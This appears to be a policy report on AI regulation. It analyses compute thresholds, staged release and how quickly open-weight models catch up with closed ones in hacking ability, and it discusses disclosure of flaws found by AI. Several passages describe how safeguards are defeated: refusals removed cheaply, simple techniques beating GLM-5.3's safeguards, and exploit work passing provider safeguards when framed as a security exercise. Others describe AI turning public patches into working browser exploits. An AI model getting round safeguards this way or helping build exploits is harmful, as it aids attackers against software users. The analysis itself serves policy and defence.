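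Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, a third would cost about $8 million, while removing refusals can cost a few dollars. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a similar gap. ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* shows that the bill would have covered fine-tuned models only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Such cutoffs exempt thousands of harmless small projects, and it is hard to see how a rule based on computation could catch a cheap harmful change without also catching all of them.

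Distillation leaves a larger gap. The first version of the RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. At the price used above, that buys about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of the main threshold. The amended definition mentions only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so New York dropped the only clause in these laws written for distillation. The EU counts the computation used to generate artificial training data, but that is usually far less than the computation used to train the stronger model.

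In the early case of distillation described above, the copy took 3% of the original's computation. As a rough example, if a developer could do as well with a model that took 5 × 10^26 operations, the copy would take 1.5 × 10^25, which is slightly above the EU's threshold and far below the American one of 10^26. A copy made with so little computation is unlikely to keep 97% of every ability, especially on long tasks such as a break-in, but the developer could use six times as much and still stay under the American threshold.

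All three laws count only the computation used in training, not the computation used at run time. A user can let a finished model reason for longer, or run it many times and keep the best answer. Tom Davidson and colleagues, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), surveyed ways to improve a trained model, including better prompts, tools and software for acting in several steps. They estimated that most of these improved a model as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some as much as a 20-fold increase. A single new fivefold gain would use up the whole margin between 10^26 and 5 × 10^26. Legislators could hardly account for such gains in advance, since the developer doesn't know what users will do with the model years later.

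Downloading a model matters most for amateurs, and it involves no training. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that companies that only use, host or build on other people's models fall outside New York's definition of a frontier developer. A teenager running a downloaded copy on a gaming PC also falls outside it.

### The argument for counting operations

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the fullest case for thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They want regulators to use compute as a first filter for choosing which models to examine closely, and to base any precautions on the results of that examination.

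A compute threshold has to work before anyone knows what a model can do. Developers can calculate the number of operations in advance from their plans, whereas they can't test a model's abilities until it exists. For example, a run on 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and working at 40% of full speed for 100 days, takes about 7 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's. Regulators can check the figure against the number of chips and the length of the run.

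Heim and Koessler also value the link between computation and cost. Training with 10^26 operations costs about $250 million at the price used here, so the threshold excludes universities, hobbyists and nearly all start-ups. The few companies it covers can afford the tests. Developers also have a strong reason not to avoid the rule by using less computation, because the same methods would usually produce a worse model.

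Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued the opposite in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She thought the thresholds then in use were likely to fail because the relation between computation and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Newer small models often outperform much larger older ones, partly because of better data and the methods that Davidson and colleagues surveyed. Governments had also offered little evidence for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. A fixed threshold could therefore burden a large, harmless model and miss a small one specialised for a dangerous task.

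Heim and Koessler don't want training compute to decide everything, and Hooker doesn't call it irrelevant, but they disagree about how well it indicates a model's capability. Among models built in the same year with similar methods, the one with the bigger training run is usually more capable, which is enough for a first filter. The comparison becomes unreliable across several years, and a number fixed in a statute is applied to models from different years. Anthropic's disclosure gives Hooker's side some new support even within a single year, because one company's methods can apparently be good enough to keep a frontier model under a threshold meant to catch it.

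Hooker's argument is stronger for misuse by amateurs, because an amateur needs a fixed level of ability, and the computation needed for a fixed level falls fastest. Heim and Koessler's filter can still find the newest and most capable models, where such an ability tends to appear first.

### Lowering the line

Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. At the sixfold rate, the lower threshold would keep an ability covered 15 months longer. McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because Anthropic believes its training is more efficient. The investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, objects that it would burden smaller companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that a federal bill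 drafted by Anthropic, with a threshold of 10^25, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

Sacks has a point that a falling compute threshold would eventually require hobbyists to file safety reports with the state. To keep covering models as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2026, the threshold would have to drop sixfold every year, to 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 4.6 × 10^23 after three. Because chips are also getting cheaper, the cost of a training run at the threshold would fall from $250 million to $29 million after one year, about $400,000 after three and less than $6,000 after five.

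Hooker proposed a threshold that moves with the field, for example one set to cover a certain share of the largest recent models. That would keep the number of regulated companies manageable, but the threshold would rise as models grow, so models with last year's dangerous abilities would fall below it even sooner than under a fixed threshold.

Someone also needs the authority to change the threshold. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new act of parliament. California's legislators considered letting the Attorney General adjust one of SB 53's definitions but then removed that power, according to the committee analysis. They also dropped models below the compute threshold from the bill. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*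 (2025) includes the legislature's finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

### Measuring ability instead

A rule could be based on what a model can do, regardless of how much computation it took. Better algorithms don't weaken such a rule, because it still covers a model that has the same ability but needed less computation. Anthropic's draft bill combines the two approaches. It uses a compute threshold to identify frontier models, but the government could block one only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026).

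SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk already includes similar figures, along with expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks without meaningful human involvement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Much amateur misuse falls short of these triggers, so they can't also serve as a general limit on crime. A model that helped 10,000 people each extort $20,000 would cause $200 million in losses and still fall short, and fake sexual images would barely count toward them.

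Testing a model's capabilities is also harder to do well than calculating its compute. A model may fail a test only because the testers used poor prompts or too little computation, and a user might later get better results. Testing every model would be expensive, and testing only the large ones would again require a compute threshold.

Companies have discussed pretraining loss as a measure between computation and ability. It shows how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree not to pass certain limits, based partly on loss, until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. More efficient methods lower the loss just as larger training runs do, so such limits would account for much of what a count of operations misses. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't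 depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A long reinforcement learning stage could therefore make a model much better at hacking without changing its pretraining loss. Pachocki and Kaplan are also concerned with how quickly the most advanced models improve, rather than what people can do with an older model at home.

### Regulating the developer

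Lawmakers can also choose companies by size and apply the rules to everything those companies build. New York took a step in this direction with an amendment that defines large developers by revenue instead of spending on computation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Better algorithms don't reduce a company's revenue, and a developer can't escape such rules by splitting a training run or building a smaller model. But the American laws currently use revenue only to add duties for companies that have already trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

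Dropping that condition would bring the smaller Claude models under the rules, but it would do little about open-weight models. The developers that matter for amateur misuse are those that give their models away, which may have much less revenue than those that sell access, and small companies that distil a rival's model, which may have hardly any.

California may go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recommendations from November 2026 that include baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing during training and after release, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. If the state required tests before a developer published weights, and could act on a bad result, it could delay amateurs, which the current reports don't do. The delay would be short without cooperation from other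 countries, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. The shutdown order would work only on closed models.

### How much warning a threshold gives

The current laws are better at producing information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, describes the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for later policy. Someone preparing for amateur misuse needs to know how early that evidence will arrive.

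Suppose a developer notifies the European Commission of a new closed model in January 2027, then spends three months finishing and testing it. If an open-weight model catches up four to seven months after the April release, and an altered copy follows within days, amateurs could have the ability between August and November. Because developers must notify early, the Commission would have seven to ten months' notice, rather than the four to seven it would have if it first heard of the model at release. California requires the public report only by the day of release, although large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

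Officials learn from the first notice only that a model is large. They learn that it can write exploits from the tests, so they may have closer to one month's warning than three. They may have almost none if the first developer whose model can write exploits publishes its weights at once.

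## How long staged release holds

Unlike a duty to report, staged release keeps the model away from most people for a time. The delay ends as soon as the developer opens up access or someone else releases an equally good model.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 14 February 2019 but published only the smallest version. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam and abuse. It decided to release larger versions one at a time and look for misuse between releases.

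| Date in 2019 | Release | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | Smallest GPT-2 | 124 million |
| May | Second GPT-2 | 355 million |
| 20 August | Third GPT-2 | 774 million |
| 22 August | Replica by two Brown University researchers | 1.5 billion |
| 5 November | Full GPT-2 | 1.5 billion |

The full model came out just under nine months after the announcement, but the restriction had stopped working by then because a substitute was available after six months. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, the two researchers from Brown, had trained their replica with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing, and it did about as well as the original on most tests. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced in June that he would publish his own replica, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. OpenAI said in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated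 the model. Most of them kept their copies private, so the delay depended partly on the goodwill of people OpenAI didn't control.

OpenAI monitored online discussion of GPT-2 and worked with outside researchers who studied how people might misuse it. By November it had seen some talk of using the model for spam and phishing but no strong evidence that anyone had done so, which was one of its reasons for releasing the full version. Nine months of watching the weaker versions couldn't prove that the strongest was harmless, but nobody has since traced a wave of disinformation to GPT-2.

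In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, spent $73 to train a model that matched GPT-2 on a standard set of tests, using eight rented chips for about three hours. He estimated that training GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000, so the cost fell about 590-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. At the 8.5-fold yearly rate used earlier for a $100 million model, it would have fallen to about a cent, which is one more reason to distrust that rate for small training runs.

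### Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a restricted release on 7 April 2026, according to Chmura's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, who are Anthropic staff, write that the company wanted to give defenders a head start before attackers had equally good models.

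On 14 August Z.AI announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company planned to hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed no Chinese developer had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons before. Z.AI then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

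Just under five months passed between 7 April and the end of August, and Z.AI's own delay accounts for about a tenth of that. The five-month figure depends on whether GLM-5.3 really matched Mythos Preview.

Anthropic had both models try to build working exploits. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) gives the scores from 410 attempts with each model. Z.AI's own announcement used Mythos 5, the successor that Anthropic released in June, as the comparison. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report two of Z.AI's results, and eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* adds a third.

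| Test | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits in 410 attempts | 50 (12%) | Mythos Preview: 56 (14%) |
| CyberGym, triggering known flaws | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| ExploitBench, building exploits | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, exploits in six hours | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |

The two models scored too close together in Anthropic's test to show which was better. The difference was 1.5 percentage points, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of four if the attempts were independent. The near-tie on CyberGym is less informative because Epoch AI considers that test essentially saturated, meaning the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer rank them. The two exploit tests are less saturated, and GLM-5.3 scored well below Mythos 5 on them.

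ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. It gives partial credit for each of 16 steps towards full control of the target, so a score of 54% doesn't mean that the model could exploit 54% of the flaws.

In July CAISI had measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview on ExploitBench and 21.4% for GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model. Z.AI's 54.4% may not be comparable with CAISI's 57.2%, because Z.AI's set-up may have been more generous. Z.AI's score for Mythos 5 was 21 points higher than CAISI's for Mythos Preview, although Epoch AI judged Mythos 5 only modestly better. CAISI's own assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September found it the most capable open-weight model for hacking, according to Fasano and colleagues. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, 日本時事新聞 reports in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超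 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

GLM-5.3 did less well on whole attacks. The security company Irregular ran it through 13 multi-stage scenarios, and it completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). No open-weight model had done better in Irregular's tests. In a similar earlier test, GLM-5.2 completed none of the challenges, often getting through the early stages and then failing to build on them, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs in that earlier test. Because GLM-5.3 never succeeded in 10 of its 13 scenarios, its average can't have been more than 23%, so if the scenarios were comparable, it was still behind Mythos Preview.

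Five months is therefore a fair figure for building exploits and probably too short for carrying out a complete attack.

Anthropic's restriction may not account for all of that delay. Anthropic doesn't publish weights, so the realistic alternative in April was to sell Mythos Preview to everyone with safeguards. The restriction delayed amateurs by the full period of nearly five months only if they could have got round those safeguards at once. If the safeguards had held, amateurs would have had to wait for GLM-5.3 anyway. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never defeated those on Claude models. This suggests that much of the delay for amateurs would have happened without the restriction, though Anthropic was testing its own product and a skilled attacker would try more than simple techniques.

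Z.AI's two-week delay can't have done much to keep the open version safe, because the screening and monitoring the company had added don't come with a downloaded copy. GLM-5.3's size was a greater obstacle for amateurs. With 320 billion parameters, the model would need about seven 24-gigabyte gaming cards, so most amateurs would have to rent chips.

### Why the measured gaps differ

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding an earlier closed model that performed about as well and counting the months between the release dates. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's combined score for hacking. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarises work by Lyptus Research, which rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human expert. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses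 an index of general ability.

| Measured by | Open-weight model | What was tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated attack on a network | Just under 7 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 |
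| Lyptus Research | GLM-5 | Hacking, by length of task | 5.7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking, combined score | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Best models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 on average |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 3.4 |

The type of task explains part of the spread. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The 18 easiest need a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the eight hardest usually need more than ten years' experience. AISI also ran the models ten times through a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take an expert about 20 hours to break into. Open-weight models did relatively worse on this long attack, where one failed step can end the run. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for a step or because it lost track of a long plan.

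Even the simulated network was easier to attack than a real one. It had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it can't show when a model could break into a well-guarded company.

Developers can also tune a model to public tests. CAISI, whose tests include some that no developer has seen, put GLM-5.2 six months behind on general ability, compared with 3.4 months on the public index. On an unpublished programming test, GLM-5.2 scored significantly below Claude Opus 4.6, which it had matched in hacking.

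The number of tokens a model can use on each attempt may matter more than either. In Lyptus Research's tests, GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. When the researchers let it process up to ten million tokens on the tasks it had failed, the figure rose to 10.5 hours. Since 2024, the length of task that the best models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months, so the gain from the extra tokens matched about ten months of progress at that rate.

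Most comparisons give the open and closed model the same number of tokens, but an amateur has a fixed amount of money. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $6.12 per task with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Opus 4.6. The same budget would therefore cover about two and a half times as many attempts with the open model, which makes the practical gap shorter than four months.

The results for Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot AI published on 27 July, show how much the choice of score matters. In a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) ran it ten times through the same simulated network. On average it completed 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It also scored 32% on ExploitBench but never gained full control of a target, which the best closed models did for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

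In one of its ten runs, however, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack. Mythos Preview had been the first model to do that, so open-weight models were less than four months behind when measured by the date of a first success, though they still hadn't caught up in average progress. One success in ten runs is weak evidence, since the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

### From a past gap to a future wait

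All these figures start from a new open-weight model and measure how long ago a closed model was as good. An official who has just seen a new closed model needs to know how long it will take for an open-weight model to match it, and that wait can be longer for two reasons.

Researchers usually measure the gap between closed and open-weight models when a new open-weight model comes out, which is when the gap is shortest. If a closed model is slightly better than the one just matched, open-weight models won't match it until the next open release. In the summer of 2026 that extra wait was only four to six weeks, as GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 successively became the best open-weight model for hacking. The wait would grow if such releases became rarer.

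Mythos Preview may also be unusually good at hacking. Epoch AI estimates that it was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% chance that the true figure was between three and 13 months. If open-weight models had kept following the trend four to seven months behind, they would have taken 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview. AISI warned against extrapolating from its figures because of jumps like this.

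In Anthropic's exploit test, GLM-5.3 repeated the jump in under five months. Axios reported that Z.AI had trained the model specifically on hacking exercises, which may have let it catch up faster in hacking than in other skills. On Epoch AI's combined score, GLM-5.3 was level with the closed models of January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview came out. By that measure, there was still no open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview in August.

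### What release dates leave out

A model exists before its developer announces it. Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos Preview from the stronger one that defenders received in April. If a company uses a model internally for two months before announcing it, and an open-weight equivalent appears five months after the announcement, the company has had the ability for seven months by then. The two extra months help defenders only if the company shares what it learns. They don't change when amateurs get the ability, because amateurs have to wait for the open-weight release.

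Someone could also steal the weights, which would reduce the gap to close to zero. LLaMA leaked after Meta had given the weights to approved researchers, whereas the defenders in Project Glasswing use Mythos Preview on machines that Anthropic controls. A careless partner could let outsiders use the model for a while but couldn't give them a permanent copy. A thief who broke into the developer's systems could copy the weights, and a spy agency that did so would have little reason to publish them. Amateurs would then gain nothing, but the gap between release dates would badly overstate the delay for that agency.

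Rival closed models are the more ordinary problem for staged release. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview. According to Digital Today, it succeeded 71.4% of the time on AISI's hardest short tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and completed the simulated network attack in two of ten runs. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI concluded recent gains were not limited to one family of models. Epoch AI found the April version of Mythos Preview much better at developing exploits, and noted that some comparisons had used the weaker internal version.

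Anthropic's restriction could therefore delay people who needed Mythos Preview's skill with exploits, but hardly anyone for whom GPT-5.5 was good enough. OpenAI's safeguards held those people back instead. By late June OpenAI had made its specialised hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Organisations have to register to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's strongest hacking models, so an amateur would still need a false identity or someone else's account. By the time of the Kimi K3 assessment, four publicly released closed models had completed the simulated attack.

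### Access for the US government

Governments can add their own stage to a release. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no licence requirement.

Giving the government early access to a model doesn't necessarily delay amateurs. Suppose an American company has a closed model ready on 1 January, and a Chinese developer will publish an equivalent on 1 June whatever happens. If the American company waits 30 days for the government, the measured gap between the two releases shrinks from five months to four, but amateurs still get the ability on 1 June. The government gains a month to test the model and warn others. Amateurs would wait longer only if the Chinese developer needed access to the American model to finish its own, for example to train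 on its answers. Even then, the delay would be at most 30 days.

The order came two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it did not affect when that model came out. It could have affected GLM-5.3 only by delaying a later American model that Z.AI was learning from, and there is no public evidence that it did.

According to Yellow's *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 Just Beat GPT-5.5*, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within 48 hours, and both models went offline for all customers. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Z.AI released GLM-5.2 one day after the order, though CAISI dates the open weights to 16 June.

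This withdrawal probably didn't lengthen the delay either. It lasted less than three weeks and didn't affect downloadable models. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 six weeks after the withdrawal ended. At most, it interrupted anyone training a model on answers from Fable 5 or Mythos 5. It also took both models away from defenders and gave customers a reason to try an open-weight model, which no government could withdraw.

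A Lawfare writer concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on securing their systems. That is right about permanently controlling a fixed capability. But Anthropic claimed only a head start for defenders, and a few months can help if they use the time.

### Making the estimate

An estimate of how long a new restriction will hold should start from the gap in the relevant field. For hacking in late 2026, that gap is four to seven months. The gaps for general ability are mostly shorter, so using them would make the restriction appear to end too early.

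A restriction holds only until someone publishes an equivalent model, however long the developer planned to keep it in place. If a company intends to limit its model to defenders for a year but others will publish an equivalent after six months, the restriction holds for six months. If the company will publish its own weights after three months, it holds for three. The open-weight developer that is catching up can extend the wait by restricting its own model at first, as Z.AI did for two weeks, unless a rival releases an equally good model sooner.

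Suppose a closed model with a new hacking ability appears in January 2027, and its developer plans to restrict it for a year.

1. The gap of four to seven months puts an open-weight equivalent between May and August 2027.
2. The open-weight developer most likely to catch up has said it will test its model with partners for a month before publishing the weights. If it has no close rival, the range moves to June to September. If a competitor is about to publish, it stays at May to August.
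3. If tests show that the closed model is far ahead of the trend, the late end has to move. A lead of seven months, like that of Mythos Preview, would extend it from August 2027 to March 2028. The early end should stay where it is, because GLM-5.3 caught up on exploits without any such delay.
4. A rival closed model with weak safeguards could give amateurs the ability before May. The forecaster should state this as a separate risk with its own probability, since no measured gap includes it.

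If the forecaster doesn't know whether a competitor is close, a sensible range would be May to September 2027 for an ordinary advance and May 2027 to April 2028 for a large one. Amateurs could have an altered copy a few days after the weights come out.

In April 2026, the same method would have given a somewhat late forecast. AISI's internal measurements, the latest then available, showed a lag of 6 to 10 months, which would have put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between October 2026 and February 2027. GLM-5.3 matched it on exploits at the end of August, more than a month before that range began. By then, a forecaster concerned with complete attacks would still have had no clear reason to change the estimate.

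## Whether the delay reduces harm

A delay always postpones some harm, because amateurs can't misuse an ability they don't have yet. It also reduces the harm that comes afterwards, but only if defenders use the time to improve their defences faster than the ability spreads. In hacking, that mostly means finding the flaws the new model can find, fixing them, and getting people to install the fixes.

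Suppose a closed model finds many flaws, and an open-weight model that can find the same ones comes out five months later. If defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every *h* months, the share still open after *d* months is 2^(−*d*/*h*). Defenders who fix half every three months have 31% left when attackers get the open-weight model. If they take ten months to fix half, 71% are left, and the delay has helped much less.

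The result depends only on the ratio of *d* to *h*, so halving the time it takes to fix flaws has the same effect as doubling the delay. For the slower defenders, either change would leave 50%. A company can speed up its own repairs, but it cannot control when a developer in another country publishes a model.

The average share of flaws fixed can be misleading, because criminals can target the organizations that fix flaws most slowly. If banks fix half of their remaining flaws every three months and hospitals every ten, and both start with the same number, about half of all the flaws remain after five months, but hospitals still have about 70% of theirs. On the other hand, sensible defenders fix the most dangerous flaws first, so the danger falls by more than the share of flaws fixed.

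A fix also has to be installed. Researchers at Anthropic noted in June 2026 that a large fraction of real-world harm comes from flaws that are already public but patched on only some devices.

### What defenders did with the time

Project Glasswing gave its partners nearly five months with Claude Mythos Preview before anyone could download GLM-5.3. By early June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 severe flaws, according to Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds between April and July. Anthropic's scans of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. Of all these flaws, more than 33,000 have so far been rated high or critical.

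The 129,000 figure comes from a survey of only some partners. Anthropic, which makes the model, expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, but this is an extrapolation. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) also points out that outsiders can't easily tell how many of these flaws the partners have fixed, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products quietly.

Open-source software leaves more of a public record. Anthropic (2026) keeps a running count of the flaws that its models have found in it:

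| Stage | Number by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by the maintainers | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger | 217 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the last number with the first and calls the result a staggering failure. By that measure, defenders have fixed 0.6% of the flaws. Cornelißen compared the two sets of figures and found that the individual numbers agree but measure different things. The 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Only 217 of those have the status "fixed" in the ledger.

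Dividing by 37,966 also understates how quickly maintainers fix flaws, because that total includes flaws nobody had reported to them. They had fixed 12% of the flaws that were reported, which is a better measure but still low. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and Anthropic sells the model that finds them, so neither is neutral.

Much of the delay occurs before reports reach the maintainers. The outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the possible flaws, and Anthropic calls this human review the bottleneck. Of the reports, 1,862 had gone through this review. The other 3,225 went to maintainers without an independent check and may include false alarms.

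An earlier snapshot of the same page gives a rough estimate of *h*. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the figures for 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of fixes for 97, leaving 1,499. Over the next 5.4 months, maintainers fixed another 532. Even if all of these were on the May list, 967 of the 1,499 (65%) would have remained, so *h* was at least 8.5 months. At that speed, a five-month delay would leave two-thirds of the flaws open.

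This estimate could be too pessimistic, because the list includes bugs that maintainers see no reason to fix and Anthropic may not hear of every repair. But some of the 532 fixes must have been for flaws reported after May, which would make the true *h* longer. Flaws were also reported faster than they were fixed, so the number reported but not fixed nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

Better reports might speed up fixes. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI-assisted search that has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and he says maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He credits checking each flaw and attaching reproducible evidence before a maintainer sees it. He is describing his own service, and 15 projects is a small sample, but the gap between 80% and 12% is large enough to take seriously.

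### Side effects of the patching surge

Anthropic's programme accounts for a small part of the rise in published flaws. VulnCheck counted 93,450 new entries (CVEs) in the public catalogue of known flaws from January to 9 November 2026, and could credit 442 of them to Anthropic. To keep out unreliable reports, Epoch AI counted only severe flaws reported by 21 established organisations, such as Microsoft, Google and Mozilla, and still found a spike. It thinks easier discovery is almost certainly one of the causes.

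Free software maintainers, often volunteers, have to read all these reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer program curl, received reports of five supposedly confirmed flaws from Mythos in the spring. After hours of checking, only one minor flaw remained. Of a later batch of 34 reports, his team rejected 19, rated six as low severity and had nine left to review. Since 26 October, curl has required reports of low- and medium-severity flaws to be made in public, where attackers can read them too.

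Unreliable severity ratings are part of the problem. In one analysis that VulnCheck cites, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. Maintainers who can't trust the ratings have to investigate every report to find the important ones.

Fixes can also do damage. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) mentions research by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new flaws. Jeremie Harris, head of the AI security company Gladstone AI, has warned that rushed fixes can cause disruptions.

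Deadlines may soon get tighter. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that from January 2027 Anthropic plans to give maintainers 30 days to work on a severe flaw before its technical details become public. If *h* stayed at 8.5 months, 92% of such flaws would still be open after 30 days. The real share should be lower, because deadlines are meant to make people work faster and severe flaws probably get fixed sooner than the rest. But if maintainers couldn't meet the deadline, attackers would get the details while the flaw was still open.

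### What attackers could do after GLM-5.3

Even a successful fix can help an attacker. Open-source developers usually publish the corrected code some days before the update reaches users, an interval security researchers call the patch gap. Anyone who compares the old code with the new can work out what was wrong. Exploiting the gap used to take a lot of time and skill.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could create such exploits. The model received only information that was public when each version of the Firefox browser came out. It had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking anything.

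GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 each. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Firefox has several layers of protection, so the model had to combine flaws. Against the most recent versions, it used one that nobody had published. Epoch AI reported that flaw to Mozilla, Firefox's maker, which fixed it on 27 October. No provider's safeguards stopped the work, although the researchers had presented it as a security exercise.

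The $1,000 does not include preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including experiments to build a realistic test environment. An amateur starting from nothing could not afford that, but if someone skilled published a working set-up, the next user would pay only for the run. An attacker would also have to lure people to the page and profit from the stolen files.

Similar attempts on Google's Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed. Ament and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

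Mozilla had early access to Mythos Preview and used it to find and fix many flaws months before these tests. Firefox still wasn't safe, partly because attackers could learn from each new fix where to look. Firefox and Chrome now ship weekly updates, which shortens the gap but doesn't close it when an exploit takes less than two days.

### What attackers are known to have done

People began to call October 2026 "Black October" because so many serious flaws came to light within a few weeks. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) lists eight cases from about a week, including one in which someone posted Linux flaws in the wrong group chat.

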